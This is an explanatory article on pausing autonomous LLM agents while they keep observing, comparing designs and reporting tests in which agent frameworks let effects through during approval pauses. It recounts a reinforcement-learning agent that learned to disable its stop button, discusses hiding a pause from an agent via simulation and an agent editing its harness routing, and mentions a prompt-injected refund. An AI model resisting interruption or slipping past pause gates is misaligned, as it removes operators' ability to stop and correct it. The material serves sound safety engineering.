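# Pausing an autonomous agent while it continues observing and learning

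## What it means to pause action but not observation

An autonomous agent is a computer program that pursues a task over many steps. It repeatedly takes in data about its surroundings, decides what to do, does it, and takes in the result. Many current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that continues text. Other software feeds the model data and turns its output into commands that, for example, edit a file, send a message or restart a server.

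A pause is a reversible stop during which an agent has no effects but may go on observing, predicting and perhaps learning. Effects are changes outside the agent that it cannot take back by itself, such as a sent message or a deleted file. An operator pauses the agent by blocking its effects while letting data keep flowing in. Shutdown ends all of the agent's processes, with no promise that they will resume. That is often more than the operator needs, because only some of those processes change anything in the outside world.

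A hypothetical agent maintains the servers for a company's web service. When 8% of requests fail, the agent proposes restarting the database. A restart would cut off every customer who is still connected, so the operator on duty pauses the agent. An engineer instead throttles traffic by limiting how many requests reach the database each second. The paused agent keeps watching as the error rate falls from 8% to 1%.

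### The action loop

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe an agent while assuming very little about its insides. There is a set of possible observations and a set of possible actions. A history is the record of what has passed between agent and environment so far:

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t)$$

An agent is then a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible action. This function is usually called the policy and written $\pi$, so that $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The environment is a similar function that takes a history ending in an action and returns probabilities for the next observation.

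*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) writes an LLM agent's policy as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and $c$ is the context, the text given to the model at that step. The past can influence such an agent only by changing $c$ or $\theta$.

One turn of the action loop then runs as follows:

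1. The agent observes. A monitoring system delivers $o_t$: 8% of requests are failing.
2. It updates its beliefs. The software adds the new figure to the context, and perhaps to a stored file of notes.
3. It predicts. The model works out what would probably follow from a restart, from waiting, or from adding a server.
4. It chooses an action $a_t$: restart the database.
5. It carries the action out. The software sends the command, the database restarts, and the next observation $o_{t+1}$ comes back.

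A pause belongs between steps 4 and 5. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides the loop more finely, into seven points where supervising software could intervene: plan formation, context retrieval, tool selection, argument generation, action commit, output return and the sealing of the audit record. Action commit is when the agent's command crosses the system boundary. The command can be blocked locally until then, but afterwards someone has to compensate for its effects, and some actions, such as sending an email (Tallam's example), can't be undone.

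In symbols, let $g_t$ be the setting of an execution gate, a component outside the agent that must admit each effect before it happens. The action that reaches the world is

$$\tilde a_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } g_t = 1 \\ \varnothing & \text{if } g_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that nothing happens. The next observation depends on $\tilde a_t$ and not on what the agent proposed. (Reinforcement learning has a related formal scheme, interruption, in which operators replace the agent's actions with others.) The notation has no slot for the engineer who throttles the traffic. From the agent's side she is part of the environment, and her decision reaches the agent only if it shows up in some $o_t$. An agent that receives the error rate but not the change log sees the errors fall for no visible reason.

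The definitions from Abel and colleagues also give a way to say what a pause with continued observation removes and what it keeps. They call an agent's influence on its later observations *empowerment*, and the influence of observations on its actions *plasticity*. Both are amounts of information. Plasticity, for instance, is positive exactly when knowing the observations reduces uncertainty about some action. If the environment ignores everything an agent does, the agent's empowerment is zero, however capable it is. A closed gate turns the world into such an environment for as long as the pause lasts. Plasticity can survive, because the definition allows one time window for the observations and another for the actions:

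$$\mathbb{I}(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d})$$

When the window $a{:}b$ falls inside the pause and $c{:}d$ falls after it, this quantity is above zero if the drop to 1% changes what the maintenance agent does once it resumes acting. It would be zero if the operator had frozen the whole program and nobody had passed on the missed readings, since the agent would never have received them. Abel and colleagues also sketch a variant that measures influence on the agent's internal state instead of its actions, which suits a period when those actions have no effect.

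### Six processes, each with its own switch

An engineer building a pause needs finer distinctions than "observing" and "thinking". Six processes matter, and in principle the engineer can turn each one on or off separately.

Passive observation is receiving data that the agent did not request, such as an error rate that the monitoring system sends every minute. An active query is a request for data, such as a search through last week's logs. A query is also a kind of action because it sends something out, and an agent that is still allowed to query keeps some influence over what it sees. A state update changes the agent's context, beliefs or stored memory but not its weights, while a weight update changes the weights. Planning covers prediction and choice and ends in a proposal, which execution turns into an effect.

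| Process | Full shutdown | Frozen checkpoint | Waiting for approval | Pause with continued observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | Off | Off | Off, except for the reviewer's answer | On |
| Active query | Off | Off | Off | Operator's choice |
| State update | Off | Off | Only when the answer arrives | On |
| Weight update | Off | Off | Off | Operator's choice; usually off |
| Planning | Off | Off | Off until the answer arrives | On |
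| Execution | Off | Off | Off until approval | Off |
| Way back | A new start, if any | Resume from the saved state | Resume with the reviewer's decision | Resume with an updated state |

The bottom row separates shutdown from everything to its right. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, implements this difference in code. The operator can pause and resume a session as often as they like, but the software allows no transition out of the stopped state. Pausing freezes the agent's own code, which reaches a checkpoint between actions and blocks there until the operator resumes the session.

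Freezing an agent requires a saved state to return to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how LangGraph, a software library in which developers lay out an agent as a graph of steps, provides one. When the graph reaches an interrupt point, the library saves the current state to permanent storage and hands control back to the program that called it. The graph stays stopped, possibly for hours or days, until a human reviews the state and gives input. It then resumes from the checkpoint with that input added. Pausing an agent without the component that saves its state would in effect shut it down because, as *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) warns developers, the interrupted case could never finish.

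Waiting for approval is mostly the same mechanism with a person as the wake-up condition, so its column closely resembles the frozen one. Tallam uses "pause" for suspending the agent until a specified condition resolves, and "escalate" for sending the decision to a higher authority and waiting for the response. Both suspend the agent's execution as a whole, so a "pause" function in agent software does not necessarily leave the agent able to observe.

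One practical reason the last column is rarer is that most LLM agents observe *inside* the loop, so stopping the loop also stops the observing. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes this for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop or browser through screenshots. Such an agent takes a screenshot, reasons, acts, sleeps for a fixed time and starts again, and it sees nothing between screenshots. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the gap between screenshot and action averages 6.51 seconds, and the paper cites a finding that a pop-up arriving in that gap can lower task success by 47%. It proposes a small separate model that watches the screen continuously and can cancel the main model's reasoning, or discard its pending action, when the screen has changed. This model was built to save time and avoid outdated clicks, not to pause the agent. But if missing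 a few seconds can do that much harm, an hour's pause without a separate stream of observations would probably be considerably worse.

Suppose the operator had frozen the maintenance agent when it proposed the restart and resumed it an hour later. Its context would still contain an 8% error rate and a pending restart, and unless something made it check again, it would restart a database that had already recovered. An approval button has the same weakness if the reviewer approves the restart after a long delay and the agent doesn't check the database again first.

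### Three things that go by the name of learning

Whether the paused agent "learns" from the falling error rate depends on which of three changes the word covers.

A paused agent that keeps observing may only be adding to its context. For example, if it reads the line "error rate now 1%", that line stays in its context and affects every later step of the session. The line is lost when the session ends or the context fills up, unless something has saved it.

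A paused agent may also write to memory by storing a note outside the model. For example, it might note that throttling cleared an overload, and software could add that note to the context a month later when errors rise again. Adding to context and writing to memory are both state updates.

A training process may instead change the weights, making the model more likely to propose throttling even with an empty context and no notes. A reviewer then has no file to open to find the lesson. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes knowledge in weights as hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update, and gives these as the reasons most deployed agents keep their memory in stores that people can inspect.

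Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as learning. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for describing the parts of such agents, uses "learning" only for writes to long-term memory, including changes to the weights, and calls adding to the working context "reasoning". Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, also count a change after deployment as learning only if it persists. Mirtaheri and colleagues, by contrast, treat context as a full channel of adaptation alongside the weights. The disagreement matters for pauses because the agent's "execution stage" in the 2023 framework carries out both external actions and memory writes. An engineer who simply disabled that stage would stop the agent from taking notes as well as from restarting databases. The operator may want that, but it should be a deliberate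 choice.

A typical LLM agent continually adds to its context while it runs, and many agents also write to a memory, but very few change their weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that such an agent begins each session from the same frozen weights even when its notes improve its performance, and *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) also describes deployed agents as largely static. These papers propose or criticise memory systems, which may slightly bias their accounts of common practice. But *CLaaS* (2026), which has the opposite interest, also describes training as typically offline and infrequent. It presents an exception, a research system that collects a deployed agent's live experience in a buffer and trains the model on it in the background. An operator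 who pauses an agent connected to such a system has to check separately whether the training has stopped.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a 9-billion-parameter model through 109 tasks in four environments and scored it on each task before it could adapt to that task. Replaying earlier attempts in the context raised mean success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave a frozen agent an external memory of verdicts and corrections. With the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that looked things up in a fixed collection. The agents in both experiments learned from feedback on their own work, which a paused agent doesn't do, so there is no reason to expect gains of that size from observation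 alone. The results still show that an agent keeps most of its capacity to change when its operator forbids weight updates.

Some of that change may be unwelcome. A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in data that an agent reads, and *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* warns that automatic memory writes can turn a passing injection into a lasting one. A maintenance agent that reads logs for an hour with its memory on is exposed to this risk.

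The operator who paused the restart still has three questions to answer. The first is how to block action so that the restart doesn't happen even if the command was already on its way when she pressed the button. The second is whether the agent should be allowed to learn from what it observes, and if so, whether in its context, its memory or its weights. The third is who may grant each permission, including whether the person who can let the agent read the error rate can also let it search the customer database or execute again.

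## Designs that suspend action and keep data flowing

The operator who wants to stop the maintenance agent from restarting the database can choose from at least five designs. She can put the agent to sleep, block its output, have someone else act through its controls, record its proposals next to the engineer's decisions, or move it into a simulation. The designs differ in what reaches the agent, what changes inside it, what happens to the actions it chooses, and what information the software gives it about the pause. That information largely determines what the agent concludes when the error rate falls from 8% to 1%.

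### Checkpoint and sleep

The baseline is the frozen checkpoint, in which no data flows. LangChain's documentation page *Interrupts* describes how the company's LangGraph library does this. A developer calls `interrupt()` inside a node, which is one step of the agent's graph. The call raises an exception that reaches the runtime, the program that executes the graph. The runtime saves the state under an identifier and passes on the developer's question. To resume, the calling program supplies the same identifier and an answer, and `interrupt()` returns that answer.

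In the server example, the operator sees the question "Restart the database?" next to an error rate of 8%. The agent's internal state doesn't change while the restart is pending. When the operator answers an hour later, the software passes the agent only her answer, with no information about what happened during that hour.

The operator can answer with more than a yes or no. LangGraph accepts any value that can be written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and a developer can define a form that the answer must match. If the form required the current error rate, the operator would have to look it up before approving. The agent would then resume with whatever information about the pause the operator had entered.

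When a run resumes, LangGraph reruns the interrupted node from its first line, including any code above the `interrupt()` call. LangChain warns developers about this because a node that creates a record before asking for approval will create a duplicate on each resumption. A node that reads the error rate before asking for approval will also read it again, and this time it will get 1%. This is an easy way to get fresh data, provided the developer also writes the code that compares the two readings and cancels the restart.

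An agent that stops observing while it is paused loses more when its facts go out of date quickly. The worked example in *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* is an assistant that is asked whether a company may immediately dismiss an employee for expense fraud. It drafts an answer, rates the case as high risk and stops, and a reviewer then sees the draft and the policy passages behind it. Those passages will probably be the same tomorrow, whereas the maintenance agent's facts go out of date within minutes.

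(Sleep can also be less complete than it looks. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that an approval pause in LangGraph can suspend one branch of an agent's work while a parallel branch goes on acting.)

Tallam gives this kind of pause a formal definition. It takes the current execution state $\sigma$, a condition $\varphi$ for resuming and an optional timeout $\tau$:

$$\text{Pause}(\sigma, \varphi, \tau) \;\to\; (\sigma_{\text{paused}}, \text{resumption token})$$

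Execution resumes from $\sigma$ when $\varphi$ becomes true or $\tau$ runs out. Later checks can then use the evidence that $\varphi$ holds, which Tallam calls its witness. For the maintenance agent, $\sigma$ contains the 8% reading and the pending restart, $\varphi$ might be "the operator has approved", and $\tau$ might be an hour.

Read literally, the timeout is a hazard, because if nobody answers within the hour, the agent resumes at the point where it was about to restart the database. An operator who pauses for safety should either omit $\tau$ or use Defer, another of Tallam's primitives, in which a missed deadline leads to a new decision about the action.

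The definition also doesn't specify what happens to data that arrives during the pause. It provides for only one new piece of information, the witness of $\varphi$. A monitoring system that reports every minute produces sixty readings in an hour, and the definition allows them to be discarded or queued until the agent resumes. An engineer could also feed them to the agent as they arrive, but the agent would then resume from a later state $\sigma'$ instead of $\sigma$. In $\sigma'$, the error rate is 1% and the agent may no longer be considering the restart. The definition therefore suits an agent that sleeps through the pause, but it needs an amendment to cover one that keeps observing.

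Developers face much the same choice with messages that people type while an agent is working. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the decisions involved in designing a harness, the program around a language model that turns its replies into actions. A harness can queue a new message for the next turn, add it to the running turn at the next step, or refuse it while the turn is closing. A queue kept only in memory is lost if the program restarts, so storing it with the conversation seems clearly better for a pause of several hours. Joshi's catalogue comes mostly from building one harness and testing ten others by hand, so it is a good guide to which choices exist but not to how common each is.

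### Blocked output

In the second design, the agent's loop keeps running, so it still receives every reading and proposes actions, but a closed execution gate replaces each proposal with "do nothing". This is closer to what Tallam calls Narrow than to Pause, because Narrow lets an agent proceed with fewer capabilities, and here the operator removes every capability that could cause an effect.

The maintenance agent proposes its restart at 8%, but the restart does not run. A minute later the agent sees 7%, then 5%. By the time the figure reaches 1%, the agent has probably stopped proposing restarts, and its latest proposal fits the current state of the database. The main advantage over sleep is that no old command is waiting to run.

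Keeping the loop running takes some work, though. In a simple harness, a turn ends when the model replies with plain text and no tool call, so an agent that writes "I will wait for the error rate to fall" has ended its turn and will receive no more readings until a message starts a new one. The software has to either send each reading as a new message or give the agent a harmless "wait for the next reading" tool. With the tool, the whole pause happens inside a single turn, and turns have limits. Joshi's harness stops a turn after about 100 steps, so an agent taking one step a minute would stop after about an hour and forty minutes.

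A long pause also fills the context. Harnesses handle this by compaction, which replaces older conversation with a summary. Joshi reports, from a probe rather than one of the paper's full tests, that a decision made by clicking a button instead of typing can drop out of the summary. If the operator's click on "Pause" reached the model in that form, compaction could remove the only notice that the agent is paused. The gate would still block actions, but the agent would start proposing them with no record of why they fail. A harness can avoid this by treating the pause as a standing rule and reinserting it from its source after every summary.

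Then there is the blocked command itself. One of Joshi's rules is that every tool call must get exactly one result, so the gate has to return *something* when it blocks the restart. The choice of words has consequences:

- "Success." A developer might reuse a dummy tool from testing that always returns this. The agent's context would then show a restart followed by a recovery, and the agent could reasonably note that restarts cure overloads.
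- "Outcome unknown, check before repeating." This is the right message after a crash, when the software really can't tell whether the command ran. From a gate that has just blocked the command it is needlessly vague, and it sends the agent off to investigate.
- "Denied, do not retry." Joshi lists this as a failure when the person only pressed Stop and refused nothing. After the pause, the agent might avoid a restart that the operator would by then be happy to allow.
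- "Did not run. The operator has paused all actions and readings will continue." This is true, and it explains the next blocked command as well.

Even with the last message, the agent has no explanation for the recovery unless it also receives the engineer's change log. The software must also detect what happened for the message to be true. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode of the harness, the recorded result was "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished in all three trials.

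Blocking the agent's output costs more than putting it to sleep because the operator pays for the model to process each reading. One reading a minute means sixty model calls an hour, each with a longer context than the last. The operator can save money by waking the agent every ten minutes, or only when the error rate moves by more than a percentage point. The agent's knowledge would then be a few minutes old, which is still much better than being an hour old.

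### Replacement

Stopping all action is sometimes a mistake. A database that rejects 8% of requests will keep rejecting them if nobody acts, and a robot that freezes in a doorway will keep blocking it. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a kill switch that can either freeze a robot or let a person drive it to safety by remote control.

In a replacement design the action that reaches the world comes from somebody else:

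$$\tilde a_t = b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the choice of a person or of a simpler fallback policy, such as a rule that throttles traffic whenever more than 5% of requests fail. In the server example, the engineer takes over the agent's own control interface and sends the throttle command through it. The agent goes on receiving readings, now from a system that someone is actively repairing. The software can discard its proposals or stop asking for any, which saves most of the cost of planning.

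Under blocked output, the engineer also throttled traffic, but through a separate tool that the agent's software did not monitor. Under replacement, the command passes through the agent's interface, so the harness records $b_t$ without anyone having to connect a change log. The agent can then see that the error rate fell after the throttling.

For this to help, the record must show who acted. If the harness writes the throttle command into the context in the same format as the agent's own tool calls, the agent resumes with a history in which it decided to throttle, with no sign that a person overruled it. It may repeat the choice, which would be welcome here, but it may also treat the engineer's other commands as actions it is permitted to take. For an LLM agent, a label such as "command issued by the on-call engineer during a pause" avoids the confusion. Agents that learn numerical values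 for their actions have a harder problem, because replaced actions can distort those values even when they are labeled.

Replacing the agent also introduces the replacement's own mistakes. The engineer might throttle too hard and turn away paying customers. A fallback rule is quicker and cheaper than an engineer, but it uses even less information about the situation than the agent it replaces.

### Shadow mode

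Shadow mode replaces the agent's actions with someone else's and compares the two. At every step, the agent must propose an action $a_t$, and the software stores it next to $b_t$, the action actually taken.

Shadow mode is familiar from automated driving. Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade publication, quotes a letter in which Tesla describes running features in the background of customers' cars "without actuating vehicle controls". While a person drives, the feature computes what it would have done, and Tesla compares that with what the driver did. The letter also describes comparing the features with Tesla's existing driver-assistance system, so the comparison need not be with a human driver. Tesla mentions hundreds of thousands of cars and billions of miles. This is the company's own account. It supports the claim that shadow mode works at a large scale, but not any claim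 about how well the features drove.

A car feature starts in shadow mode without ever having been in control, whereas a paused agent enters shadow mode halfway through a task. This makes little difference to the recording but does affect the agent. An LLM agent's context contains its earlier commands, so the harness must report what happened to the restart the agent proposed a minute ago. The harness can return an honest stand-in result, as in the blocked-output design. Alternatively, it can rebuild the context at every step from actual events, including the engineer's commands, and ask the agent only what it would do next. Rebuilding the context keeps the proposals comparable because each one starts from the true history. It also prevents the agent from carrying forward any of its earlier reasoning.

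For the server incident, the record might look like this:

| Error rate | Agent's proposal | Engineer's action |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Restart the database | Throttle traffic |
| 5% | Wait | Wait |
| 1% | Wait | Loosen the throttle |

Before anyone lets the agent act again, a reviewer can use such a record to measure how often the agent agrees with the engineer, in which situations it disagrees, and whether it would have acted earlier or later. She can also count proposals that break a rule, such as restarting while customers are connected, because she can identify these without knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted.

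The record cannot show whether the restart would have worked. Only the engineer's action has an observed outcome, so a disagreement shows that two choices differed and leaves open which was better. A small calculation makes the limit exact. Suppose a reviewer looks at 100 incidents, each settled by a single decision. The agent and the engineer agreed on 90, and 85 of those ended well. They disagreed on the other 10, where the engineer's choice worked 6 times. The engineer's success rate is 91%. The agent's would have been somewhere in the range

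$$\frac{85}{100} \;\le\; p_{\text{agent}} \;\le\; \frac{85 + 10}{100}$$

because its 10 unexecuted proposals could all have failed or all have worked. The agent could be six points worse than the engineer or four points better. The width of the range equals the rate of disagreement, and collecting another thousand incidents of the same kind would not narrow it. To do that the reviewer needs some further assumption or a different source of evidence. She might have an expert judge the ten cases, for example, or try the proposals in a simulation.

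The 90 agreements also give too favorable a picture of the agent, because people and agents tend to agree on routine cases. Agreement on those cases is little evidence of how the agent would handle an unusual incident, which is what the operator most wants to know.

The problem is worse in longer tasks, because every reading after the first disagreement reflects what the engineer did, not what the agent would have done. The agent can propose what to do at 5% in a throttled system, but it never faces the minutes after the restart it proposed, when thousands of customers might try to reconnect at once. A driving feature that would drift slightly towards the edge of the lane never has to recover from the drift, because the human driver keeps the car in the middle. Shadow mode can therefore miss small errors that build up over many steps.

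### Redirection into a simulation

Riedl and Harrison proposed their design to address a worry about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Interrupting such an agent reduces the reward it collects. If it happens to do something that prevents the interruption, it collects more, so it may learn to disable the stop button. Riedl and Harrison wanted a button that people could press without the agent noticing any loss of reward.

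When the operator presses the button, the agent's sensor readings come from a virtual copy of the environment, and its commands go to a virtual body in that copy. The physical robot halts and switches to remote control so that a person can move it out of danger. The agent keeps receiving data, but the data is synthetic. It receives no signal that it has been paused, because the design depends on its not noticing.

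Returning the agent to the real robot is awkward because the robot may be somewhere else by then, so Riedl and Harrison do it in two phases. First, the software copies the agent and switches off learning in the copy, which drives the robot back to work while the original goes on learning in the simulation. Once the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever seen, the software deletes the copy and reconnects the original, so the original never experiences the unrewarded trip back.

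The experiment used a grid world, a board of cells on which a simulated agent moves one cell at a time. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each cell. It earned 10 points for each time step on a blue "work" cell and lost 1 point for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walked around the board and sometimes pressed a button, which moved the agent off the blue cell in a random direction. The agent could also walk to the button and disable it. Training ran for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

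| Condition | Reward per trial | Did the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training, ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, simulation with two-phase return | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions during training, simulation with immediate return | 9,758 | No, but always in a modified layout |

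The ordinary button produced the behaviour Riedl and Harrison feared. With the simulation and the two-phase return, the agent scored as if nobody had interrupted it, and it left the button alone. The return procedure mattered, because when they dropped it, moved the button and removed the penalty for being off the blue cell, the agent disabled the button every time.

The 9,967 in the fourth row includes reward the robot did not earn. The robot spent 263 of the 1,000 steps away from the blue cell, either under remote control or on its way back. Each of those steps earns 11 points less than a step on the cell, so by the paper's own scoring the robot's actual work was worth about 7,070. Counting the extra reward is fine if the aim is to keep the agent from learning to resist the button, but it makes the agent's estimate of its own performance wrong by design.

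The same feature is a serious drawback for the maintenance agent. The agent restarts a simulated database, and the simulated error rate then follows the assumptions of the simulator's programmers. The agent never observes the real fall to 1%. When it comes back, its context records a restart that never happened in the real system and omits the throttle that solved the problem. This is the only one of the five designs that gives the agent *false* observations. For an operator who wants an up-to-date agent, it is worse than sleep, which only leaves the hour missing from the agent's record.

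The design also works only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from the world. The 2017 experiment did not test this assumption, because the simulated grid was a perfect copy of the "real" one and a tabular Q-learning agent cannot represent the idea of a simulation. Riedl and Harrison acknowledge that grid worlds are very easy to simulate convincingly, and call for tests in visually richer ones. They based the assumption on video game graphics, which they expected to become indistinguishable from camera images before long.

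An LLM agent is much harder to deceive with a simulation than an agent that uses a Q-table. The maintenance agent can search last week's logs, compare timestamps and look up a customer's account, so a simulator would have to give answers that fit everything already in its context. Its training text very likely included descriptions of sandboxes and staged tests, and a single inconsistent log entry might be enough for it to conclude that it is in a simulation. This argument doesn't rest on measurements, but anyone who wants to rely on the deception has the burden of showing that it works. If the agent recognises the simulation, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves outside.

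Riedl and Harrison also offer no safety guarantee if the agent can inspect and modify the code that routes its inputs and commands. An agent that administers servers may already be able to do this, since it could well have access to the machine its own harness runs on.

A simulation is more useful when the operator tells the agent about it. She can leave the agent connected to live readings, block its output, and tell it that it may try the restart on a copy of the database. This gives her some evidence about whether unexecuted proposals would have worked, which shadow mode leaves unresolved, though the evidence is only as good as the copy.

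### Choosing between them

The designs combine fairly easily, and a combination looks best for the server incident. The agent receives live readings while the gate stays closed, gets an accurate message about each blocked command, and sees the engineer's actions labelled as the engineer's. The harness logs the agent's proposals for later comparison. Sleep remains the sensible choice when the relevant facts change slowly or nobody wants to pay for an idle agent, as long as the agent must recheck those facts before it acts. The ratings below are judgements based on how each mechanism works, because the evidence for the designs comes from settings too different to compare directly.

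| Design | Freshness of knowledge | Risk of unwanted effects | Cost | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and sleep | None until someone supplies new data or the agent checks again | Low during the pause; high on resumption if an outdated action is still pending | Very low: storage only | High: one saved state that does not change |
| Blocked output | Live, or as recent as the last time the software woke the agent | Low if the gate holds; misleading results for blocked commands can cause errors later | Moderate: model calls throughout the pause | Medium: a growing context and a list of blocked proposals |
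| Replacement | Live, including the results of someone else's actions | Depends on the person or fallback policy in control | High with a person, low with a simple rule | Medium: the record must show who took each action |
| Shadow mode | Live | Same as replacement, since the agent's proposals never run | High: model calls, a person or second system, and the comparison | High for what the agent would do; none for how it would have turned out |
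| Redirection into a simulation | None about the real world | Low during the pause; high afterwards, because the agent resumes with a false history | Very high: a convincing copy of the environment | Low: reviewers must separate simulated events from real ones |

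## Whether a paused agent has stopped acting

Every way of pausing an agent assumes that none of its actions reach the outside world after the operator pauses it. In July 2026, Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, and this assumption failed in some form in all of them.

### Four guarantees

Whether a pause worked depends on when an effect counts as having happened. Khan uses the commit point, after which the tool can't take the action back by itself. This is similar to Tallam's action commit. An email commits when the tool hands it over for delivery, and a payment commits when the tool sends the request that captures the money. The maintenance agent's restart would commit when the database server accepts the command. If the server had already accepted it when the operator pressed the button, a pause could not have prevented the restart. Planning the restart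 or asking permission for it doesn't count as execution.

Let $c_e$ be the time at which effect $e$ commits, with $c_e = \infty$ if it never does, and let $n_e$ be the number of times it commits. The agent pauses at $t_p$, a person decides at $t_d$, and the software reports a cancellation or timeout at $t_s$. An effect is gated if the pause is supposed to hold it back. Khan's four guarantees are then:

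| Guarantee | In symbols | For the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| No gated effect happens between the pause and the decision | $c_e \notin [t_p, t_d)$ | The database keeps running while the operator thinks |
| A rejected effect never happens | $c_e = \infty$ | If she says no, there is no restart |
| Each effect happens at most once, even if the software repeats a step on resumption | $n_e \le 1$ | One approval leads to one restart |
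| No effect happens after the software has reported a cancellation or timeout | $c_e \notin (t_s, \infty)$ | Once her screen reads "cancelled", the danger is over |

Khan wrote these guarantees for approval requests, cancellations and timeouts. In a general pause, every effect is gated and $t_d$ is when the operator lets the agent act again. The guarantees hold for a pause of any length, but they don't ensure that anyone ever decides, that anyone can undo an earlier effect, or that the plan still makes sense when someone approves it.

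No framework promises all this in a formal specification. Khan infers it from function names and the vendors' documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing the execution of the graph, not of one branch. Khan therefore claims only that the frameworks behave differently from what operators are led to expect, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which differences are bugs.

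### Where the frameworks failed

Khan's main tests use tiny workflows of ordinary functions and no language model, so the results depend only on the framework, and anyone can repeat them without paying for model calls. In each test, an "effect" is a line that a function writes to a log exactly at the commit point. Khan fixed the condition for failure before running each test, so every result is a yes or a no.

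The most serious failure occurs when one parallel branch pauses and another continues. Suppose the maintenance agent decides, in a single step, to restart the database and email every customer about the restart. The developer requires approval for the restart. The framework starts both branches at once, and the restart branch waits for the operator while the email branch sends the email. The operator rejects the restart, but her customers have already received the email announcing it.

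This happened in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no prior approval step to bypass. An operator who wants to pause the whole agent needs every branch to stop. Saying that the developer should have required approval for the email too is reasonable if the goal is to approve particular actions, but it doesn't help her pause the whole agent.

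A faster operator wouldn't have prevented the email either. In Khan's traces, the parallel action takes effect before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver her answer. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

To find out which effects still happen during a pause, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph, each with one approval gate. All 577 effects that ran in parallel with the gate *in the same step* happened during the pause. The pause blocked all effects in later steps, both the 331 on parallel branches and the 363 that came after the gate on its own branch.

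Khan's other tests covered resumption, cancellation and timeouts:

| Framework | Parallel effect during an approval pause | Effect repeated on resumption | Effect after reported cancellation | Effect after reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
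| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | No, but the timeout is reported only after the effect lands |

The effects repeat because LangGraph reruns interrupted nodes. If an agent restarts a replica database and then, in the same node, asks permission to restart the main one, it would restart the replica again when the operator approves. The three frameworks without this failure record completed work and don't redo it.

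Whether a tool keeps acting after a cancellation depends mostly on how it is implemented, which the operator can't see. In the Python frameworks, a tool keeps acting when it runs on a separate worker thread, because cancelling the run doesn't stop the thread. The same tool written as an asynchronous function cancelled cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried it. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous version finished its work after the program had acknowledged the cancellation. Joshi's 30-second command also kept running after it was interrupted.

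### How often a real agent would leak

The tests without a model show that the leak exists, but how often it occurs depends on whether models plan in parallel. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often a model put a consequential action in the same turn as a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs, the highest overall rate, and in 75% of runs on its worst task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4% of runs, and a DeepSeek model, queried through DeepSeek's own interface, did so in none.

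Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to produce such plans. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential action happened during the approval pause. These were all the runs in which the model had produced the parallel plan.

The second result depends on the design of Khan's test workflow, which put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If the approval had been attached to the consequential action itself, the same plan would have let through only a harmless lookup. The 215 leaks confirm that LangGraph runs the parallel branch during a pause, and Khan presents the perfect match as confirmation of this mechanism, not as a surprise. The number of leaks is a poor guide to how often deployed agents would do damage.

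Two consequential actions in one turn are more worrying, because approving or rejecting one does not affect the other. Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. On $\tau$-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that Khan did not write, models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Across 431 turns with tool calls, no consequential action shared a turn with a harmless lookup. Claude never combined two changes, but GPT-4o did in 9 of the 52 turns in which it made any. When Khan wrote tasks that called for two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also deliberately induce parallel changes. After reading a support ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o made parallel changes in 95 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7.

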